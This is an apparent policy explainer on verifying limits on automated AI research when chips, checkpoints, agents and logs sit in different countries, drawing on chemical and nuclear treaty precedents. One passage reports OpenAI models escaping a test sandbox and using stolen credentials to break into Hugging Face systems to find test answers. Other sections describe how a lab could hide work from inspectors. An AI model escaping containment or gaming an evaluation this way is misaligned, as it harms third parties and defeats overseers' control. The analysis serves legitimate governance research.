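# The inspectable site when AI research is spread across cloud regions and countries

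## Why is it hard to say where AI research takes place?

An inspectable site is whatever an international agreement lets inspectors enter or examine. In nuclear arms control, this has usually meant a physical place, such as a missile base. AI research has no such obvious place. A company can plan its experiments in one country, run them on rented computers in a second and store the results in a third, and it may own none of the buildings. Anyone who wants to check compliance with a limit on AI research must first decide where the inspectors should go.

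The limits discussed here concern automated AI research, in which AI systems, not people, choose, write, run or interpret a large share of the experiments. A research agent is an AI system that does this work over many steps, writing code and launching jobs on other computers. For example, to make a model learn from less data, a human researcher would think of a change to the training method, write the code, start a training job, read the results and try again. A research agent can repeat these steps by itself for hours or days, and a lab can run many agents at once.

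Labs can automate their research to different degrees. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published research in June 2026 arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase. Writing code is only one part of research, and a person may still pick the experiments. Many researchers worry about a further step they call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their own successors and each generation builds the next one faster than people could.

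### What a restriction might forbid

No government has written such a restriction, but commentators have sketched several. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) lists some that inspectors could enforce. Inspectors could limit how long agents may work without human intervention, monitor how much computing power a lab uses to run its own models internally, and stop AI systems from taking high-stakes actions such as starting a training run or approving a model's release. They could also identify the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether each is meant to make models more capable.

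In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo gives examples of what a lab might have to prove. One is that a given set of chips only runs finished models and trains no new ones. Another is that the model a lab uses for its internal research is a specific model that has passed certain tests.

All of these rules limit how machines and buildings are used, but none bans the machines or buildings themselves, which makes compliance hard to inspect. Unlike a missile, which is always a weapon, a chip can be used to run a forbidden experiment one day and to answer customers' questions the next.

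### What inspectors add

Governments can learn a lot about large data centers without sending inspectors. Satellites can identify them by their cooling equipment and power lines, and the electricity a site draws gives a rough idea of how many chips it runs. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 30 megawatts, including cooling and the surrounding servers. Chip makers' records give a separate count. AI Frontiers proposes that states force the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records, compare the totals with the computing power that known projects have declared, and check the results against satellite images and electricity data. Since very few companies make advanced chips, this should work fairly well for detecting a large secret data center.

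Power use and chip sales records are much less useful for detecting forbidden work in a known data center than for finding a hidden one. A data center drawing 30 megawatts looks the same from outside whether its chips are training one large model, running 2,500 small experiments on eight chips each, or serving customers. Sales records identify only the buyer, who may rent the chips to somebody else.

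Company reports can add details about what the chips were doing, but the company being examined writes them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent rules in several places require AI developers to report on their own systems, and concludes that such reports do not replace external oversight.

An inspector can compare these pieces of evidence. For example, she can ask an engineer why one job took 4,000 chips over a weekend, find that job in the lab's logs, see whether a person or an agent started it, and check that the machines in the log exist. AI Frontiers argues that this would be easy to arrange, because most AI companies already keep logs of jobs and experiments and could give inspectors read-only access to them. It may be right about the logs, but nobody has yet tried this with inspectors from a rival state, and a lab that expected inspectors could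 keep some of its work out of the logs it showed them.

People also disagree about whether verification is technically feasible. AI Frontiers responds to skeptics who say that a determined government could fake the workloads that monitoring equipment observes, and that tools for checking a computation without exposing trade secrets are not yet robust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, deliberately made pessimistic assumptions but still concluded that states could check many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some would need major investment in new equipment.

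### Where the politics stands

The question moved from research papers into politics on July 28, 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that the signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down now. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed the message.

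The signers argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so each would want proof that the others had slowed down too. They agree on little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the personal comments beside the signatures differ considerably.

The statement came after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, Nolan writes. During those days, an inspector would have learned of the intrusion at Hugging Face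 rather than at OpenAI.

Talks between the United States and China have moved more slowly. They date back to the May 2026 summit in Beijing, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the planned AI discussion among the summit's main results. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a channel for communication and nothing like a treaty. Six days later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI risks and benefits, with another round due in November. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two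 sides would also share testing methods as part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting in November brought no move toward inspections. President Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

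No government has given foreign inspectors the right to check AI research. An alert channel depends on each government choosing to report its own accidents.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats in working out what the United States and China could check about each other. On November 24, 2026, the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by Shih, Song and ten colleagues (2026). They first draw on past cooperation to consider how far the two countries could work together on verification. They then examine how to turn a broad goal into a concrete, testable claim, and discuss three approaches they regard as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. They add that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

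Other groups have described work that fits these labels. Oversight relies on people with access, and a far-reaching example would be whole-lab inspection, the AI Frontiers proposal to put foreign inspectors inside AI companies. Proof-based methods use cryptography. Lawfare explains that one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the result in a form that lets the other party confirm, without seeing the data, that the right program ran on the right data. Infrastructure-based methods presumably rely on equipment in or around the data center. For example, Amodo is building a pilot that puts taps on the network cables of a rack of Nvidia chips so that a checker can later repeat part of the computation and compare the results.

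Whichever approach states prefer, someone has to decide which cables to tap and whose staff to question, and this is hard to do in a rented data center.

### Who runs a rented data center

Up to five kinds of company may share the work in a building with only one name on the gate, and each of them knows something different.

| Role | What it supplies | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
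| Landlord | The land and the building, often the grid connection | Who leases which hall |
| Operator | Power inside the building, cooling, guards, door access | Who came in, and how much power each hall drew |
| Chip owner | The servers and the chips in them | How many chips there are, and their serial numbers |
| Cloud provider | The software that assigns machines to customers, plus network and storage | Which customer used which machines, and when |
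| Tenant | The code, the data, the models and the research agents | What the work was for |

One company may fill several of these roles. A large cloud provider can own the building and the chips and run both. At the other extreme, a cloud provider leases a hall from a landlord, pays an operator to keep it running, and fills it with chips that belong to a finance company. The provider may also rent the whole installation to a second cloud provider, which sells the capacity to the lab. Frontier labs also tend to contract with more than one provider, so a single lab can depend on several such chains of companies.

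Different parties hold physical control of the site and knowledge of the research. The landlord and the operator can let an inspector in, but they don't know what the chips are computing. The tenant knows exactly, but may have no employees in the country where the building stands. An inspector who sees only the hall will find racks, cables and a power meter.

Cloud companies also make the location harder to identify because they sell capacity by region. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider offers to customers as a single location. The customer picks the region and the provider's software picks the machines, so the customer may not know which building did the work. An agreement that named "the data center that Lab L uses" could refer to five buildings, or to a different one each week.

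The results of training are even easier to move. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume training. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under half an hour. Labs have an innocent reason to make such copies, since a fire or power failure could otherwise destroy weeks of training.

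### An example: Lab L

In an invented example, Lab L, an AI company, and P, its cloud provider, are both State A companies. L's research agents run in State A, and L keeps its encryption keys there. Its experiments run on 20,000 chips in P's cloud region in State B. A storage service automatically copies L's checkpoints to State C. States A and B have joined an agreement that restricts automated AI research, but State C has not. State A is the inspected state, the one whose compliance the others want to check. State B is a host state because the chips are on its territory.

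One night an agent in State A decides to test a change to L's training method. It writes the code and sends a job to the region in State B, where P's software finds 8,000 free chips. The machines there obtain a key from State A, decrypt the training data, train for six hours and save a checkpoint. A copy of the checkpoint reaches State C within the hour. The agent reads the scores and launches the next job before anyone at L arrives at work.

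Inspectors in State B could count the chips and, with P's help, confirm that L's account had used 8,000 of them, but they could not read the code without L's keys and would find nobody from L to question. In State A they would find the staff, the keys and the agent's logs, but they would have to take L's word that the logs matched what the machines had done. The checkpoint in State C might settle this, because the experiment itself produced it, but it is encrypted and State C has made no commitments to anyone.

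Where the research took place depends partly on what the agreement restricts. If it limits how long an agent may work alone, the breach happened in State A, where the agent ran. If it caps the computing power used for automated experiments, the evidence is mostly in State B. A duty to hand over or destroy a forbidden model would achieve little while a copy remained in State C.

Before travelling, inspectors with doubts about Lab L would have to settle three questions. The first is which site they may inspect, which could be L's offices, P's region, the stored checkpoints, or everything L controls, wherever it is. The second is whose cooperation they need, since P holds the usage records and L holds the keys. The third is whose consent they must have, since the agents, the chips and the copies are in three different states.

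## Where are a frontier lab's chips, checkpoints, agents and records?

To keep the example simple, Lab L uses one cloud provider and one region. Real frontier labs often rent computing capacity in buildings whose addresses they do not publish. Anthropic has disclosed more than most because it had to describe its main contracts to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### What the labs rent

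Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the share sale, lists the company's principal executive offices at a San Francisco street address with a private mailbox number. That address would be little help to an inspector trying to find the company's chips, checkpoints, agents and records.

The computers a frontier lab uses mostly belong to other companies. Even if it leaves the capacity idle, Anthropic must pay the three largest cloud providers a minimum of about $276 billion, of which Microsoft is due $44.9 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Google the remaining $121.3 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It also has a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). By November 10, Anthropic's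 purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, had reached $900.9 billion and ran as far as 2045 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

Anthropic is also starting to rent whole data centers through a program it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the building, while Anthropic leases the chips. The first opened in 2026. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic named Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

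The owners of such sites can be far removed from AI research. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, will own and pay for a group of new US data centers where Anthropic is the tenant. Augment Pulse describes another deal, in which a company set up for the purpose buys Google's chips with about $36 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Those chips are reportedly going to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. An inspector who looked up their owner would find this financing company, which probably employs no engineers.

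To use all this capacity, Anthropic built software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its providers. Forlini writes that it covers Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, keeps costs down and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. For an inspector, this software is the nearest thing to a map of the lab's computing, but it belongs to the company under inspection.

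Financial filings are less useful for finding sites because they give sums and company names but few addresses. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces a SpaceX agreement worth $1.25 billion a month to two data-center clusters, but finds the much larger Google and Amazon deals only within those suppliers' totals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that there is no complete public list of data centers.

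Private contracts would help inspectors more. *Structuring the Next Generation of Data Centre Tenant Agreements* (2026), a guide by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, describes tenants that sign one master agreement with a landlord and then add a short order for each new site, sometimes in another country. Inspectors who could read these orders would have a list of locations. They would need the current list, because this structure lets a tenant add a location quickly.

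In 2025 OpenAI announced large contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, and plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the halls, Oracle supplies the cloud service and OpenAI is the tenant. Google DeepMind's arrangement is simpler because it belongs to Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centers. But Google also rents capacity to Anthropic, so inspectors checking either lab could find the other's work in the same region.

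### One campus in West Virginia

The Monarch campus in West Virginia shows how the roles divide at a single site. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August to pay Nscale, a London company, $45 billion over six years for computing capacity at the campus. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *Bloomberg* puts the contract at about 460 megawatts and notes that Nscale is the second-largest holding of the Norwegian investment group Aker.

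At the earlier ratio of 30 megawatts per 20,000 H100 chips, 460 megawatts would power about 307,000. Newer chips do more computation for the same power, so the campus could hold well over 307,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in H100 chips).

Nscale sells the capacity and controls the campus, so it is the cloud provider and probably also the operator and landlord. It may not own the chips, since such firms often finance them through lenders or leasing companies. Anthropic, the tenant, has its head office on the other side of the country. The machines are in the United States and do an American lab's work, but a visitor would need permission from a British company to enter.

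ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит Nscale $45 млрд за аренду облачных ИИ-мощностей* (2026) reports that Microsoft had earlier sought the same site. If Microsoft had become the tenant, the halls and power lines would have looked much the same in satellite images, but the code, the models and the people who could explain them would have belonged to another company.

### One training run on several campuses

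A single training run can also use several campuses. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described training the largest one across several data centers. Each group of machines held a full copy of the model and worked on a different part of the data. After every step, the groups combined the changes they had computed, which kept the copies identical.

This takes very fast connections. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of changes comes to about 2 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per parameter. A 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds to move that much, far longer than a typical training step. A lab can build much faster links between its campuses, or it can let each campus work alone for many steps before they combine results. Google DeepMind described the second method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. In tests on small models, the groups exchanged results once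 every 500 steps, and the final model was about as good as when they exchanged results at every step.

An inspector who counted the chips at one campus would therefore underestimate the size of such a run, perhaps by half or more. But she could find a complete copy of the model at any of the campuses.

### Chinese labs and rented halls abroad

Some Chinese companies train models in other countries because US export controls keep the most advanced Nvidia chips out of China. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes the best-documented case. In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese AI developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer had rented about 300 servers at a data center there, and the engineers loaded the data to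 train a model. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

The company had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program in China, because it expected changes to be hard once the data was abroad. It flew the drives in because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

The lease would have hidden most of this from an inspector, because it named a local firm as the tenant. Huang and Lin report that the developer first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using the chips, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

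Satellite images would not have helped much either. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the 300 servers had about 2,400. At the H100 ratio of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would have drawn around 3.6 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists studied sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings with no clear sign of what is inside.

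Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. Malaysia therefore had no particular reason to track them.

By August 2026 the practice had a Chinese nickname that means roughly "train abroad, run at home". *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, explains that remote rental mostly did not break US rules at the time, because those rules covered goods that crossed borders. In November the United States closed much of that gap. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that a data center anywhere now needs a US license to serve companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then told partners in Southeast Asia that it was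 temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The new rule could reduce training abroad, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to hide who the tenant is.

Outsiders may disagree about which country a lab's chips are in, as they do with Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused the company in July of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Bloomberg published details of documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside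 China, and that Moonshot disputed the documents. Both claims could be true, since a lab can rent in two countries, but nobody has settled either in public.

Data centers inside China are hard to trace as well. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 of them, run by over 60 operators. It notes that the largest tenant files no annual report with US regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15. Under an agreement between the US and China, American inspectors would have much less published material to start from than Chinese inspectors, who could begin with hundreds of pages of American securities filings.

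### The evidence, item by item

Once inspectors know which buildings a lab uses, they still have to find the evidence. The table below shows where each item usually is, though labs differ. The times for moving items are rough and assume that the lab has already rented space at the destination.

| Item | Where it usually sits | Time to move it | What a person beside the machine could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
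| Chips | Racks in a rented hall | Days to weeks | Number, type, serial numbers, power use |
| Running agents | Models on rented chips, control programs on ordinary servers | Seconds to minutes | That the machines are busy |
| Job scheduler | Servers that the lab or cloud provider runs | Minutes to hours | Nothing without a login |
| Code | An online repository, with copies on staff computers | Seconds to minutes | Nothing without a login |
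| Datasets | Storage near the chips | Hours, or months on a slow link | How many disks there are |
| Checkpoints | Storage near the chips, with copies elsewhere | Minutes to hours | How many disks there are |
| Logs | The lab's own servers, plus separate records at the cloud provider | Seconds to hours | Nothing without a login |
| Keys | A key service or a tamper-resistant device | Under a second | That the device exists |
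| Staff | Offices and homes, often in another country | Hours, by plane | Whatever they are willing to explain |

An inspector can count chips by looking, but not checkpoints, agents or records. With a power meter on each rack, she might also see thousands of chips speeding up and pausing together, as they tend to do in one large training run. Many small experiments would give a less regular pattern. She couldn't tell from either pattern who designed the experiments or whether an agent launched them.

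A research agent is harder to locate because its parts can be in different buildings. The model runs on chips and may serve thousands of agents at once. A control program on an ordinary server passes the model's output to other software, for example to start a training job, and returns the results to the model. The agent also has a transcript of everything it has read and written during the task. A transcript of a million tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) is about 4 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photograph. To move the agent, the lab copies the transcript to another region and restarts the control program there. The lab doesn't need to move the model if that region already has a copy.

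The job scheduler, which assigns machines to waiting jobs, is one of the most useful items for an inspector. Its history shows which account ran which program, on how many chips, and when the job started. In the example of Lab L, it would link the agent in State A to the 8,000 chips in State B. The inspector would also need the code and the transcript to learn why the agent requested the experiment.

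Logs come from several places, and the most detailed ones are the easiest for the lab to change. Lab L writes its own experiment logs, which record the settings and scores of each run. P keeps separate usage records, so if L deleted an experiment from its logs, P's records would still show 8,000 chips in use for six hours with no experiment to account for them.

Interviews with staff have long helped inspectors understand the purpose of an activity, but they may help less as research becomes more automated. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". When an agent chooses an experiment at night and launches the next one before morning, an engineer may honestly not know why the first one ran. The transcript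 may then be the only account of the experiment's purpose, but the reasons a model writes down do not always match what produced its decision.

### Copies, fragments and keys

An inspector who seized a disk of a frontier lab's data would usually be unable to read it later in a laboratory, for reasons that have little to do with concealment.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so many chips each hold a part of it and save that part separately. If 8,000 chips divided a 14 TB checkpoint evenly, each would save 1.75 GB. The pieces are useful only together, with a list of where each one belongs.

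The storage system then cuts the data into smaller blocks and spreads them over many disks. One common method computes four extra blocks from every ten blocks of data. Any ten of the fourteen are enough to rebuild the original, so four disks can fail without any loss. This uses 40% more space than the data alone, while keeping three full copies would use 200% more. Each disk holds blocks from many files, and often from many customers. The index that maps blocks to files is on other machines.

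Storage systems also replicate data, keeping copies in other buildings or regions. Replication can put a copy out of an inspector's reach, as with Lab L's checkpoints in State C. It can also help her, since she may need only one copy. A lab that wants to destroy a checkpoint has to find them all, including old backups and files that an engineer put somewhere for convenience.

Encryption is the greatest obstacle. An encryption program uses a key, a secret number, to turn readable data into what looks like random noise, and the same key turns it back. Cloud storage typically works with two layers of keys:

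1. The system creates a data key and encrypts the file with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts that key with a master key and returns it.
3. The system stores the encrypted data key beside the file and erases the readable one.
4. When a job needs the file, its machine asks the key service to decrypt the data key.
5. If the service approves the request, the machine decrypts the file and loads it into memory.

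The master key never leaves the key service. Lab L keeps its keys in State A, so an inspector who took every disk from the hall in State B would have all the blocks but couldn't read them. A key is usually 256 bits long, which allows about 10<sup>77</sup> possible keys, far too many to try. The inspector could still learn roughly how much data L stored and, from the storage system's records, when it saved each file.

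Inspectors can learn more from a running machine than from a seized disk, because the machine must hold readable data to compute. Somebody with the right access could copy the model from its memory. The memory's contents disappear when the power goes off, so unplugging the machine to preserve evidence would destroy the most useful part. Some recent chips can hide data in memory from the machine's owner while a job runs.

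A small master key can protect a very large amount of data, so erasing the key is an easy way to destroy the data. If Lab L erased the 32-byte master key in State A and had no backup, every file that depended on it would become unreadable at once, including the copies in States B and C. L would lose its own work too, so a lab in an ordinary compliance dispute would be unlikely to do this to its best model, but it might do it to a few embarrassing experiments that had their own key.

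### How quickly the evidence can leave

The time needed to move data is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A trillion parameters take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, so moving them over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes the 160 seconds mentioned above.

A checkpoint that lets training resume is larger. For each parameter, a common setup saves the two-byte value that the chips compute with, a more precise four-byte copy, and two four-byte running averages of recent changes, which the training method uses to choose the size of its next step. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion parameters, which takes about 19 minutes to send over the same link.

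Real models can be larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The next table includes a model of that size and the 80 TB of data from the Malaysian case. It compares the fast link with a 100-megabit-per-second link, which is a thousand times slower.

| What moves | Size | At 100 gigabits per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 160 seconds | 1.9 days |
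| 2.8 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 5.6 TB | 7.5 minutes | 5.2 days |
| One trillion parameters, resumable, 14 bytes each | 14 TB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| The data flown to Malaysia | 80 TB | 1.8 hours | 74 days |

These figures assume the lab has the whole link to itself and the disks can keep up, so real transfers may take longer. But large cloud providers have many fast links between their regions and could speed up transfers by sending parts of a file over several at once.

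The slow column helps explain why the engineers carried their data in suitcases. They expected a transfer of 80 TB to take months, so they must have had something like 100 megabits per second available between China and Malaysia. Even that link carries 540 gigabytes in 12 hours, which is probably enough for the several hundred gigabytes of results they took home. The model could therefore have left over the network, and customs officers who searched every outgoing suitcase could still have missed it.

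Chips are much slower to move. Lab L's 20,000 chips, at eight to a server, fill 2,500 servers. Each server weighs about 130 kilograms, so together they weigh about 325 tonnes, not counting racks or cooling equipment. If ten crews each removed two servers an hour without a break, removing them all would take more than five days. L would then need trucks and another building with 30 megawatts of spare power, both of which are hard to hide.

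Suppose L learns at 8 p.m. that inspectors will reach the hall in State B at 8 a.m. the next day. In those 12 hours, a single 100-gigabit link can carry about 540 TB, or 38 resumable checkpoints of a trillion parameters each. L can also restart its agents in another region and fill the chips with harmless customer requests. The inspectors would find all 20,000 chips in their racks, running permitted work. L would have more trouble hiding the move, because P's systems would normally have recorded a large overnight transfer out of the region, and L cannot edit P's records.

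## How have earlier treaties defined the place to be inspected?

The inspectors who reach the hall in State B the next morning find all of Lab L's chips and no forbidden work. Their agreement's definition of the place they can inspect determines whether they may go on to L's offices or ask about the copies in State C. Older treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear energy, missiles and nuclear tests define that place in several ways. Their drafters had to deal with factories that fill many buildings, missiles that travel on trucks and explosions in uncertain locations. Lab L can serve as a test of each definition, although the drafters did not have rented computers in mind.

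### The chemical plant and its perimeter

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry that, like AI, is mostly private and has equipment that can often serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes an industrial facility at three levels, each contained in the next. A unit is the set of equipment needed to produce, process or consume a chemical. A plant is a fairly self-contained area or building with one or more units and whatever serves them, such as a small laboratory and the records of declared chemicals moving in and out. A plant site is the "local integration of one or more plants" that are "under one operational control". It includes shared facilities such as offices, repair shops, warehouses and research laboratories.

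These terms fit a rented data center less and less well as they get larger.

| Term | Nearest equivalent for Lab L | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The 8,000 chips running one job | The next job may use other chips |
| Plant | The hall in State B | P's other customers may share it |
| Plant site | The hall, L's offices, its keys and its logs | They are in different countries |

Lab L passes the test of common control because its agents choose the experiments, its code runs on the chips, its keys unlock the data, and it can stop the work at any time. P operates the machines in the sense that it runs the power, the cooling and the software that assigns chips to customers, but it does not decide what L's jobs compute.

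L's operations in three countries are not "local" in any ordinary sense, so the definition would not cover its research as a single site. P's campus in State B, which houses many tenants, could be a plant site under P's control. L's offices in State A would probably not count, because they contain no production equipment. At a chemical works, inspectors can walk from the reactor to the office where the manager keeps the records, but L's equivalent office is in a different country from the campus.

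A member state that suspects a violation can ask for a challenge inspection, which does not depend on these industrial terms. It can go to any facility or location on another member's territory, or in any other place under that member's jurisdiction or control. The inspection site is then whatever area the request defines, and its perimeter is a line that the parties fix with coordinates or on a map. The convention distinguishes four such lines:

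- The declared perimeter is the boundary of a facility that the inspected state has already declared.
- The requested perimeter is the boundary that the accusing state asks for.
- The alternative perimeter is the inspected state's counterproposal.
- The final perimeter is the one that applies to the inspection.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the rules for drawing the perimeter of an inspected site. The accusing state should give coordinates to the nearest second if it can (one second of latitude is about 31 meters). Its line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. If the inspected state objects, the alternative line it proposes must contain the whole requested area. It can therefore keep the inspectors farther away during the negotiations, but it cannot exclude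 any building in that area. If the two sides never agree, the alternative line becomes final, but the inspected state must still give some access inside the original one.

Inspectors could draw such a line around P's hall fairly easily, but the rules for guarding it concern vehicles. The team may photograph and log traffic leaving the site and check vehicles under agreed limits, while people leaving the site and their personal cars are exempt. An engineer could carry out a hard drive in a coat pocket, and data could leave through the network cables unchecked.

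The inspected state may also cover computers or log them off to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. This is a sensible compromise at a chemical plant, where inspectors can still sample the air, soil and waste water. In a data center, where the computers are what inspectors have come to examine, the same rule would let them see only the outside of the machines.

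### Nuclear research "carried out anywhere"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its older agreements focused on material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons program from them. The agency responded with a model for stronger agreements, the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997).

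Article 18 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol defines a site as the area that the state marks out in the design information for a nuclear facility. The site also includes installations, such as waste treatment plants, that are "co-located" with the facility and provide or use essential services. Inspectors may ask to see any place on the site.

A single data center would fit this definition fairly well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adapting an IAEA practice called design information verification so inspectors could check a data center for hidden rooms that might hold undeclared chips. L's offices would still be outside the site because they are not co-located with the hall.

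One rule in Article 2 does not depend on a site. A state must describe research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle "carried out anywhere", and say where it is done, if the state has "funded, specifically authorized or controlled" it or if someone does the work on the state's behalf. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium, making fuel, designing reactors and reprocessing used fuel. The rule applies to research that involves no nuclear material.

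Article 2 is a closer precedent for AI research than any definition of a site. It requires a state to report where the work it directs is done, even if that is abroad, whereas inspectors of a plant site start with a place and ask what happens there. If a similar rule covered Lab L, State A would have to declare the experiments in State B because L controls them from State A. This would hold even though P owns the machines and the job might run in another region next week.

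The rule also covers work that the IAEA's usual methods would miss. Inspectors normally measure and count nuclear material, but designing a new centrifuge on a computer uses none. AI inspectors have a similar problem, because they could count 20,000 chips without learning anything about the experiments run on them.

Another part of Article 2 lets the IAEA name a location outside a site that it thinks "might be functionally related" to the site's activities. The state must then make every reasonable effort to describe what is done there and identify who does it. In Lab L's case, inspectors who saw 8,000 busy chips in one place could use such a rule to ask about the office, key service or agent that directed the chips. The inspectors would still need a state with authority over that location, since the IAEA puts its questions to governments.

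An AI agreement could not simply copy the text, however, because the duty to report research anywhere mainly covers research that a government is involved in. For other private research, the state need only make every reasonable effort to report work inside its own territory, and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste. Lab L is a private company whose chips are abroad, so the copied rule could miss its experiments. If State A had to approve each experiment, it would have "specifically authorized" them, and the duty to report research anywhere would apply.

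The protocol also excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". In nuclear work, studying an atomic nucleus is recognizably different from developing an enrichment process. The difference is smaller in AI, where an agent may test a general idea about learning on eight chips and use the same code in a large training run the next day. If a lab could classify its own small experiments as basic research, it would have to declare very little of its work.

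Inspectors also have weaker rights at research locations than on a nuclear site. They can ask for access to resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's declaration, but a state that cannot provide access may try to satisfy them by other means. Once there, they can look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine relevant production and shipping records. The permitted methods do not include examining research notes or computer files, although the IAEA's board can approve others. States update their research declarations once a year, by May 15, and Lab L's agents could complete thousands of experiments between two updates.

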